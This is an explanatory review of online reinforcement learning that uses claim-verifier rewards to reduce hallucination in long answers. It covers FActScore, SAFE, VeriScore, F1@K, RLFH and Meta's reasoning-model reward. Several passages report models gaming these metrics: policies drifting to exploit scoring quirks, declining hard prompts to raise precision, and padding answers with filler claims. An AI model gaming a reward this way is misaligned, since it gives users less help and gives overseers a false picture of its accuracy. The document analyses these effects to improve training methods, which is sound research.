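# Long-form factuality gains from online reinforcement learning with claim-verifier rewards

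## How long-form factuality is measured and made into a reward

Large language models sometimes write false statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. A wrong one-word answer is easy to catch, but a few invented details are harder to spot among dozens of correct ones in an answer of several paragraphs. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to reduce these errors by training a model on its own long answers. An automatic fact-checker scores each answer and the model is rewarded for those that score well, so the results depend on what the fact-checker counts. This is called *online* reinforcement learning because the model being trained (the policy) keeps writing new answers, and each round of scores changes the model before it writes the next round.

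### Why a long answer is neither right nor wrong

A program can grade an arithmetic problem by comparing the answer with the correct number, but a biography has no single correct answer to compare against. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average sentence in a ChatGPT biography contained 4.4 separate pieces of information, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If a grader gives zero to every answer that contains an error, an answer with two thirds of its facts right scores the same as one with a tenth right.

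Min and colleagues therefore judged atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They split each biography into such claims and computed the share supported by a source that readers would trust, in their case English Wikipedia. They did not call this share "truth", because a true claim that the source omits counts as unsupported. Human annotators did the first round of checking, at about $4 per biography. That is too expensive for training, where a model writes thousands of answers, so training needs an automatic claim verifier.

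### Inside a claim verifier

A verifier first uses a language model to list the claims an answer makes. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that the Japanese empress's flag is square and has a similar chrysanthemum, only smaller, on a white background. The extracted list has three claims, one each about the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape. It omits the remark about size, so extraction can lose information. Each claim also has to make sense alone, because a checker cannot verify "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "he" is.

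Next, the verifier looks for evidence. Some verifiers search a stored copy of Wikipedia, and others search the web. VeriScore, the verifier that matters most for the later training studies, sends each claim unchanged to Google Search and keeps the title, link and text snippet of up to ten results, without opening the pages.

A second model call then compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts a claim as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. It labels all other claims "unsupported". When the paper's annotators checked 320 claims by hand against search results, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the remaining 42% inconclusive. An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that ten search snippets failed to confirm, and it may still be true.

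In the last step, the verifier counts the supported claims and all the claims, and a formula turns the two counts into a score.

### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

Three verifiers recur throughout this research: FActScore, from 2023; SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024; and VeriScore, which followed a few months later.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
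|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Every statement, taken sentence by sentence | Every statement, rewritten so that it stands alone | Only statements about a checkable event or state |
| Evidence | Wikipedia, normally the subject's own article | Google Search, five queries per claim by default | Google Search, one query per claim |
| Relevance | Human annotators can mark a fact irrelevant; the automatic version has no such step | A model removes claims that it judges irrelevant | No check |

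FActScore checks claims against a single article, so it can mark true claims as unsupported. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, cite a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention the director, although the film's own page confirms it. SAFE avoids this by searching the web, but Zhao and colleagues found that it took about 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per answer without parallel processing. On 786 claims from biographies, SAFE agreed with the majority of three human annotators 84% of the time and FActScore 70%. The annotators could use the whole internet, which put FActScore at a disadvantage.

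Song and colleagues object that two older systems, FActScore and SAFE, extract everything in the text, including opinions, examples and figures of speech, and then penalize the model when no source confirms them. SAFE also splits claims too finely, so one assertion enters the score several times. From one passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on St Helena, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, adds that a reliable outside source should be able to confirm them. Three raters compared SAFE's and VeriScore's lists of claims in 360 judgments and preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

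Whether to check claims for relevance is harder to settle. SAFE does, to stop a model from answering a question about the Eiffel Tower with facts about the Nile. Song and colleagues tested SAFE's check on five texts and found that it removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant, so they left the check out of VeriScore. VeriScore therefore gives full credit to filler claims, which are supported but do not address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) later found filler claims in about two fifths of long answers.

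VeriScore has nonetheless become the usual choice. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses it as the main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. The original code takes about two minutes per answer, which was the remaining obstacle to using it inside a training loop. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel.

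### Precision, detail and recall

Precision is S/T, where T is the number of claims the verifier extracts from an answer and S is the number it finds supported. The hallucination rate is 1 − S/T. Neither measures how much an answer tells the reader, and a model can reach perfect precision with one safe sentence, so researchers also report S itself as the detail level.

A different way to value quantity is recall. True recall would need a list of everything a good answer ought to contain, and no such list exists for an open question. SAFE's designers replaced it with a target number of claims, K:

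$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

An answer with K supported claims gets full recall, and further claims earn nothing more. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall at K:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \, P \, R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If the answer has no supported claims, F1@K is zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the score is high only when both are high.

For example, a long answer to a question might contain 25 claims, 20 of which the verifier marks as supported, while a short answer to the same question contains 5 claims, all supported. With K = 20, the two answers score as follows.

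| Metric | Long answer (20 of 25) | Short answer (5 of 5) | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | Short |
| Hallucination rate | 0.20 | 0 | Short |
| Detail level | 20 | 5 | Long |
| Recall at 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Long |
| F1@20 | 0.89 | 0.40 | Long |

The order under F1@K depends on K. The short answer scores higher if K is 6 or less (0.91 against 0.89 at K = 6). Research groups choose K differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the compared models produce on each dataset, which gave 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of *supported* claims. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) fixes K at 100, and its printed formula divides the number of all claims, supported or not, by K, so false claims also raise recall. Chen and colleagues call the constant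 semi-arbitrary and report S directly. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but VeriScore's published formula caps it at 1. The choice of K is still arbitrary, and F1@K values from two papers are comparable only if K is the same.

Reporting precision without a measure of quantity can also mislead because precision tends to fall as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, varying only the length, and precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to about 90.5% at 500. They tested three explanations and found that a model that stays on one subject runs out of facts it has reliably learned and moves on to ones it knows less reliably. Early errors and the length of the preceding text had almost no effect on later sentences. A training method that merely shortens answers will therefore raise precision even if the model handles each fact as it did before.

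Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average. In their test, ChatGPT declined to write about 14% of the people, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, almost never declined. The researchers presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score. Amatya and colleagues instead assign zero precision to an answer with no claims.

In short question answering, where each question has one correct answer, the hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers wrongly. This rate also depends on how abstentions (declining to answer, or admitting ignorance) are counted. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted questions only. On their short questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, declined 83% of the time and was wrong in 48% of its attempts. Counted over all questions, it was wrong about 8% of the time.

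All these metrics give every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has almost no errors but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Neither precision nor a count of claims reflects this omission. Most training studies therefore add a win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer, usually from the model before training. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. Although crude, this measure can catch answers that are accurate but useless.

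### From a score to a training signal

To train on such a score, researchers give the policy a prompt, have it write one or more answers, and run the verifier on them. A formula turns S and T, sometimes together with a judge's verdict, into a single number, the reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward answers more probable and lower-reward answers less probable. The updated policy answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats. Different formulas encourage the policy to do different things, which explains much of the difference between studies.

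A precision of 0.6 is good for an answer about an obscure poet but poor for one about Napoleon. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the *advantage*, the difference between an answer's reward and the reward expected for that prompt. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second neural network alongside the policy to predict the expected reward. This takes extra memory and computing time, and the predictions can be wrong.

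GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not need the second network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Suppose the reward is plain precision and four answers to one prompt score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting the average of 0.7 gives advantages of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The update makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, and the first and last answers get twice the weight of the middle two. If all four answers had scored 0.7, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

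Chen and colleagues, who also sample four answers per prompt, stop at this subtraction. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original version of GRPO, which also divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.158, so the advantages become roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The division puts easy and hard prompts on one scale, but it also magnifies small differences between scores. Four answers that score 0.72, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 get the same advantages as the four in the example, even though a single mistaken verdict in an answer with 30 claims shifts precision by about 0.03.

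Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. An invented date in the best answer of the group therefore becomes more likely, along with the true statements around it. The policy has to learn to avoid such inventions over many prompts, where they lower the reward on average. To keep a single update from going too far, PPO and GRPO divide each token's new probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective.

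There is also a brake on the training as a whole, the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, describe the standard objective: training maximizes the average, over many prompts and answers, of

$$r - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here r is the reward for an answer, p_now is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, p_start is the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before this training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction measures how much more probable the answer has become. With β = 0.1, doubling an answer's probability lowers its reward by about 0.07, the same as a seven-point drop in precision. The penalty exists because the reward only approximates what the researchers want. A policy with enough freedom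 drifts toward answers that exploit quirks of the scoring, and keeping it near the starting model limits that drift. GRPO usually subtracts the penalty as a separate term instead of including it in the reward, for the same purpose.

Earlier work on factuality trained offline, on answers collected and scored beforehand. For their method FactTune, Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies per person, scored them with FActScore, and turned every pair with unequal scores into a preference for the more accurate one. They then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an algorithm that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. With Llama-2 at 7 billion parameters, the error rate in biographies was 58% lower than that of Meta's chat version of the model. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to general instructions.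 They built factuality pairs only for requests that call for facts and mixed them with pairs for helpfulness, which raised FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over ordinary alignment training, at a win rate of 51.2%. (They switched off FActScore's usual penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts, so their scores are not directly comparable with others.) They also found that the preferred answers should come from the model itself. When they instead used more accurate answers written with the help of retrieved documents, a 7-billion-parameter model's FActScore fell from 39.1 before training to 23.5. The weakness of offline training is that the scored answers resemble the model's current writing less and less as the model changes. Huang and Chen addressed this by training in three rounds and sampling and scoring a fresh batch of answers between rounds, which brings their method closer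 to online training.

### The benchmarks

Eight sets of test prompts appear again and again in the studies of this training. Only Biography is purely about people.

| Benchmark | Subjects | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | People only | 183 requests for a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page |
| LongFact | Open, with many questions about people | Questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics; studies often use a set of 250 about specific objects |
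| FAVA | Open | 141 information requests from several collections |
| AlpacaFact | Open | 241 fact-seeking requests out of 805 general user instructions |
| FactBench | Open | Real chatbot requests that tend to produce hallucinations; 532 in the hardest tier |
| Factory | Open | Difficult questions that human reviewers have checked |
| WildHallucinations | People, places, products and other named things | Names from real chatbot conversations, about half of them without a Wikipedia page |
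| LongWiki | Open | 250 questions that a model wrote from Wikipedia pages |

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist of specific, undisputed facts and because Wikipedia covers people well. However, scores depend heavily on the person. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. LongFact has 38 topics, but Song and colleagues found that six of them, including mathematics, medicine and philosophy, contain mostly "Who is" questions. LongWiki, part of the HalluLens collection, avoids the most obscure Wikipedia pages and accepts only Wikipedia as evidence. Bang and colleagues designed it this way because they reserve the word "hallucination" for statements that conflict with a model's training data or prompt, and almost every model has been trained on Wikipedia. The training studies use the word more loosely, for any claim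 that the verifier does not support.

Difficulty varies widely between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any factuality training and found a precision of 60% on LongFact, 26% on Biography and 22% on the hard part of Factory. The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. Song and colleagues compared models by F1@K and found that Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an open model, scored higher than the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on LongFact (72.0 to 64.7) but lower on biographies (30.0 to 38.1). A gain on biographies alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more accurate on other topics.

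## A 2024 study in which the model judges its own claims

In early 2024, running a full claim verifier on every training answer was too slow and expensive, so online training needed a substitute. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used PPO to train Llama-2-7B to write short biographies and summaries of book and film plots. The reward was +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. FActScore labeled the claims in 10,000 sample answers per task, and a reward model learned to predict these labels without looking anything up. Its predictions are guesses when a subject is unfamiliar, and Kang and colleagues suspected that guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low, so they compared two reward models. The "standard" one was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which contain facts that Llama had not learned,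 and it learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. The "conservative" one was trained on Llama's own answers, which are mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to score such claims low.

The share of true claims in biographies was 47% before reinforcement learning, 53% after training with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the conservative reward model also wrote at least as many true claims as the starting model. The answers were very short, however, because the starting model had learned to imitate only the first sentence of each Wikipedia article.

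Three months later, *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination), which looks up claims during training. The June 2024 version trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, with the larger Mixtral-8x7B as the judge. In the 2025 revision, which is the source of the main results, the policy judges its own answers.

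### How the model checks its own answer

For each training question, the policy writes one answer. New prompts then make the same model act as a claim verifier. It splits the answer into sentences and lists the atomic claims in each, skipping sentences that contain none. In the paper's sample answer, one claim is that *Arthur's Magazine* was possibly founded in 1923.

For each claim, the system retrieves passages from an April 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The policy uses them to give the claim one of five labels: *correct*, *hedged correct* (true, but worded with uncertainty), *vague* (the passages do not settle it), *hedged wrong* or *wrong*. The policy therefore judges its own claims against external evidence. For example, it can check a claim about when *Arthur's Magazine* appeared against a retrieved passage that gives the year as 1844, without having to recall the date. By contrast,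 methods that reward a model's own confidence use no retrieved text.

The training questions come from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles and have short reference answers. In the paper's sample prompt, the evidence includes the reference answer, which makes judging even easier. The same prompt offers the model only three labels, *correct*, *vague* and *wrong*, and its worked example labels a claim containing "likely" as plain *correct*, so it is unclear how the two hedged labels arise in practice.

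After reading the question and the whole answer, the policy also rates each claim's informativeness from 1 to 5. A 5 means the claim answers the question, a 3 means it contains relevant facts, and a 1 means it is useless or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues added this rating to keep the policy from refusing most questions or writing very little.

Self-judging needs no separate judge model, and a training run takes less than an hour and a half on 16 GPUs. However, every update to the policy also changes the judge, which could become more lenient as training goes on. But a different and much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the final evaluation, so the scores do not depend on the policy's own verdicts.

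### The truthfulness and informativeness rewards

Each claim earns a truthfulness reward:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha \, f(k_{\text{truth}}) \, |g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

Here k_truth is the claim's label and k_info is its informativeness rating. The functions f and g turn them into numbers, and α is a weight, which Wen and colleagues set to 1. Multiplying by g makes an error in an important claim lower the reward more than an error in a side remark. The formula uses the absolute value of g because f and g are both negative for a false and irrelevant claim, so their product would be a positive reward.

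Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward, which depends on all N claims in it:

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\left(\mu + \max\left(\epsilon, \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(k_{\text{info}}^{i})\right)\right)$$

The weight β is 1.2. With μ = 1 and ε = −0.9, the number inside the logarithm never falls below 0.1, which limits the penalty for useless sentences. The logarithm makes each additional claim in a sentence worth less than the one before.

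Wen and colleagues chose the values of f and g by hand, separately for the two models they trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from Alibaba) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Function | Judgment | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Correct | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| f | Hedged correct | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| f | Vague | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| f | Hedged wrong | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| f | Wrong | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| g | 5 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| g | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
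| g | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| g | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| g | 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A wrong claim lowers the reward far more than a correct one raises it. If truthfulness were the only reward, Qwen would gain from stating a claim only when it had at least a 79% chance of being correct rather than wrong, and Llama only above 92%. The informativeness reward lowers these thresholds considerably because it ignores whether a claim is true. Suppose Qwen writes a sentence with one claim that answers the question. If the logarithm is natural, the sentence gets about 0.97 for informativeness whether the claim is correct or wrong. A correct claim adds 0.56, for a total of 1.54, and a wrong one subtracts 2.13, for a total of −1.15. Qwen breaks even at a 43% chance of being right, and Llama at 59%. Below these thresholds, saying nothing gives a higher expected reward, since a plain refusal contains no claims and appears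 to get zero.

The formulas also discourage filler claims. For Qwen, a sentence with one correct but irrelevant claim earns 0.09 for truthfulness and loses 0.27 for informativeness. But the logarithm applies to each sentence separately, so the policy can earn more by spreading its claims across sentences. For Qwen, three claims rated 5 earn an informativeness reward of 1.87 in a single sentence and a total of 2.92 in three separate ones.

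### From claims to tokens

Where GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, RLFH tries to attach each reward to the words that earned it.

This takes text matching, because the extracted claims reword the answer. For example, "It was possibly founded in 1923" becomes "Arthur's Magazine was possibly founded in 1923". The program finds the longest sequence of characters that the claim and its sentence share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then locates the sentence in the full answer by the longest unbroken stretch of shared text. The truthfulness reward goes to the token where the claim ends, here "1923". The program traces the informativeness reward back to the text in the same way.

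PPO then uses these rewards to update the policy, while its second network predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. A reward affects its own token and earlier ones, but not later ones. With the paper's settings, its direct effect shrinks by 5% per token going back, to about 36% after 20 tokens. A penalty for a false date therefore falls mostly on the date and the words just before it, and a true claim two sentences later keeps its own reward. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.01 for Qwen and 0.05 for Llama.

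### Results on three test sets

Wen and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions in a single pass. They tested them on 256 other HotpotQA questions, 191 questions from SQuADv2 (another question set based on Wikipedia) and the Biography prompts. The score is the average precision of the answers, which is FActScore without its penalty for short answers. The claim counts are averages per answer.

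| Test set | Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.634 → 0.651 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 0.652 → 0.714 | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% |
| SQuADv2 | Qwen | 0.813 → 0.830 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% |
| SQuADv2 | Llama | 0.777 → 0.786 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% |
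| Biography | Qwen | 0.467 → 0.523 | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% |
| Biography | Llama | 0.487 → 0.558 | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% |

Precision rose in all six comparisons, including on biographies, which neither model saw during this training. Three of the gains are below two points and were measured on a few hundred questions or fewer, so chance could easily explain them. The number of incorrect claims fell in all six comparisons, but the number of correct claims also fell in five. Only Llama on HotpotQA became both more accurate and more detailed.

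Qwen's biography result looks weaker when refusals are considered. Qwen answered 73% of the 183 prompts before training and 59% afterwards, which is about 25 fewer people. Per answered prompt, which is how FActScore normally averages, its correct claims fell from about 15 to 10 and its incorrect claims from about 17 to 9.

Skipping people who are hard to write about raises average precision even if the other biographies stay the same. Suppose the trained Qwen declined everyone it had declined before, plus another 14% of the list. If its earlier biographies of those extra people had an average precision of 23%, leaving them out would account for the entire rise from 0.467 to 0.523. That figure is plausible for obscure people, since ChatGPT scored 16% on the rarest names in Min and colleagues' test. Skipping cannot explain all of Llama's seven-point gain, because Llama declined only 5% more.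 Even if every claim in the skipped biographies had been false, leaving them out would have raised its score only to about 0.52, so at least four of the seven points must come from changes in the biographies it still wrote.

These response rates may overstate how often the model refused. Wen and colleagues note in the 2024 version of the paper that FActScore detects refusals by typical phrases, so it can count an answer that admits uncertainty and then gives useful facts as a refusal. In that version, Vicuna's response rate on biographies fell from 83% to 69%, while its FActScore rose from 0.347 to 0.474. On HotpotQA, its response rate fell from 91% to 65%, but its answers became longer, with correct claims rising from 7.4 to 13.1 per answer and incorrect ones from 6.3 to 8.3. Wen and colleagues also examined 5,000 HotpotQA questions outside the training set, using their own pipeline to detect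 refusals, and found that Vicuna tended to decline the questions it had answered badly before training.

FActScore averages the precision of each answer, so a biography with five claims counts as much as one with fifty. If Llama's claims are pooled across all biographies instead, the share that is correct rises from 58% to 61%, less than half the increase in average precision. The improvement was probably concentrated in biographies with few claims.

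Wen and colleagues compared the scores from their evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B, with human annotations. It scored InstructGPT and ChatGPT about four points too high and the search-based PerplexityAI about ten points too low. A constant error would cancel out when comparing one model before and after training, but an error that depends on how a model writes would not. The gains on biographies, 5.6 and 7.1 points, are similar in size to these errors.

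RLFH compares well with offline training on the same Llama model. Wen and colleagues tested two forms of FactTune, a method from Tian and colleagues. The DPO form reached a FActScore of 0.506 on biographies, with about as many correct claims as the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more accurate answers reached 0.541, close to RLFH's 0.558, but produced only 5.7 correct claims per biography, against 17.3 for RLFH. RLFH's slightly higher precision, with three times as many correct claims, is better evidence for the method than its FActScore alone.

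The results do not show which of the two models suits the method better, because Qwen and Llama had different reward values, learning rates and KL penalties. For example, supplementary facts had a value of 0.6 in Llama's reward and only 0.1 in Qwen's, which may partly explain why Llama kept more of its detail.

### Finer rewards and other judges

In the 2024 paper, Wen and colleagues trained Vicuna with three versions of the reward to test whether it helps to reward each claim separately. One version combined all feedback into a single number per answer, another gave one reward per sentence, and the standard version gave one per claim. All three used Mixtral as the judge.

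| Reward given for | FActScore on HotpotQA | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 0.639 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 87% |
| Each sentence | 0.645 | 11.2 | 6.5 | 72% |
| Each claim | 0.655 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 65% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that finer feedback works better. The evidence is thin, because the difference in precision is only 1.6 points and the claim-level model skipped many more questions. When all claims are pooled, the sentence-level reward does best, with 63% of claims correct, against 61% for the claim-level reward and 56% for the answer-level reward. The effect on detail is much clearer. The model rewarded for each claim gave almost twice as many correct claims per answer as the model given a single reward for the whole answer.

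*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested RLFH's fixed positive reward for correct claims on answers that Qwen3-8B wrote from supplied documents. BALTO's own method gives −1 to the words that make a claim false and gives supported words just enough positive reward for the two totals to cancel out within each answer. On the RAGTruth benchmark, 98% of answers had no hallucination with this method, compared with 56% with a fixed positive reward of 0.3, 72% with a fixed reward of 1, and 40% for the untrained model. However, answers under the fixed rewards kept more information. In a separate test on financial questions, penalizing the whole false claim instead of only the wrong words lowered the share of error-free answers from 92.5% to 82.4%. BALTO's experiments use GRPO and leave out RLFH's informativeness reward, so they show a weakness in fixed rewards but do not measure how the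 complete RLFH method would perform.

The choice of judge had a larger effect than the granularity of the reward. In the 2024 paper, Wen and colleagues trained the same Vicuna-7B policy with feedback from six models.

| Judge | FActScore on HotpotQA | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.697 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.672 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 78% |
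| Vicuna-13B | 0.668 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 77% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.655 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 65% |
| Falcon-30B | 0.652 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 0.638 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 75% |

All six judges raised precision above the untrained model's 0.569, so even a small judge can provide a useful signal when it has evidence to read. A stronger judge did not produce a more accurate policy. Precision was highest with Vicuna-7B, the same model as the policy, and lowest with GPT-4, though GPT-4 did all its checking in a single pass to save money, which may have hurt its result. But the policy trained with Vicuna-7B gave only 4.2 correct claims per answer, down from 7.4 before training and a third as many as the policy trained with Mixtral.

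Wen and colleagues attribute these differences to how the judge models behave. Some models split answers into finer claims, some give higher informativeness ratings, and some are better at comparing a claim with a passage. Each of these traits changes the reward even though the formulas stay the same. In the 2025 version, with a fixed Qwen model as the judge, the Llama policy's correct claims per biography fell from 17.7 to 6.8. How cautious the policy becomes therefore depends on the judge as well as the hand-chosen reward values, and anyone who replaces the judge may need to choose those values again.

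## Meta's reward for accuracy, detail and relevance

RLFH's results depended heavily on which model judged the claims, and its policy answered without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues, most of them at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, changed both the verifier and the policy in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared in August 2025. Their verifier searches the web and stays the same throughout training. Their policy is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In 2025, such models had a particular problem with factual accuracy.

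### Reasoning models in 2025

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (from Alibaba's Qwen team), with non-reasoning models from the same developers. They used six benchmarks: LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact, Biography, and the hard parts of Factory and FactBench. VeriScore checked the claims, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each reasoning model's answers with its counterpart's.

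| Model | Writes out its thinking | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise than their non-reasoning counterparts on all six benchmarks. QwQ gave more supported claims than its counterpart, so its lower precision may come partly from writing more, since precision tends to fall as answers get longer. R1 was both less precise and less detailed than V3. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers in both comparisons, so a win rate above 50% is not evidence of accuracy.

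Chen and colleagues suspect that these models' training is responsible, because it rewards correct mathematics and working code but not factual accuracy. Li and Ng (2025) reached a similar view in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, where they found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucinations more common. They attribute this to noisy updates, randomness in the model's output and a tendency to settle on wrong solutions.

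Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking made two Claude 4.6 models better at questions that careful reading of the supplied text can answer, but worse at questions about what would happen next. Opus 4.6's hallucination rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on the first kind and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on the second. *PhantomBench* (2026) still found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but allowing a model to think for longer did not increase hallucination. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that on short trivia questions, thinking corrected some of Qwen3 models' wrong answers but also made some of their right answers wrong.

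### The training recipe

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can learn to reason in a way that makes its answers more factual. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally reason at length.

Chen and colleagues first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the language model they used for sorting let through many poor ones. They then had Llama 4, a larger Meta model, write 7,000 new questions. They gave it WildChat prompts as examples of what people really ask, and LongFact questions from outside the test set as examples of what calls for factual knowledge. The new questions include how saltwater barriers protect freshwater aquifers and how OLED and QLED displays differ. The team used 3,000 of the questions for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and 4,000 for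 reinforcement learning.

The supervised stage taught Llama to think in the required format. The prompt contained two examples written by the researchers, one about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 and one about the Pech Merle cave in France. In both, the writer uses the thinking text to list everything they remember, recheck error-prone details such as dates and names, and drop those that remain doubtful. In the cave example, the writer is unsure of the names of the three teenagers who discovered the cave, so the final answer leaves them out. Llama wrote ten answers in this format to each of the 3,000 questions and was trained on the most precise one. It had therefore practiced leaving out doubtful details before reinforcement learning began. It never had a search tool, so it could check details only against its memory.

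During reinforcement learning, the policy writes four answers to each question, and VeriScore checks only the part after the thinking. Checking all 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days with the original VeriScore code and less than a day with the faster parallel version. The verifier used 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs and training used another 40, whereas RLFH needed 16 GPUs.

### The three terms of the reward

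An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Every other answer gets

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

where S and T are the supported and total claims, as before. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the starting model, and 0 if it does not. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also slightly favors fuller answers. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.83, while one with fifty, all supported, scores 0.98.

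Under this term alone, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.77, so a new claim would need to be more than 77% likely to be supported. This break-even point rises as the answer improves, whereas RLFH's stays the same regardless of the rest of the answer. Removing an unsupported claim also raises the reward more than adding a supported one, by 0.031 compared with 0.009 in this example.

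The second term rewards detail directly. Because of the logarithm, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds about as much reward as going from 40 to 80. With λ = 0.1 and a natural logarithm, the step from 20 to 40 adds 0.067, equivalent to a gain of nearly seven percentage points in precision. With λ = 0.01, it adds the equivalent of less than one point.
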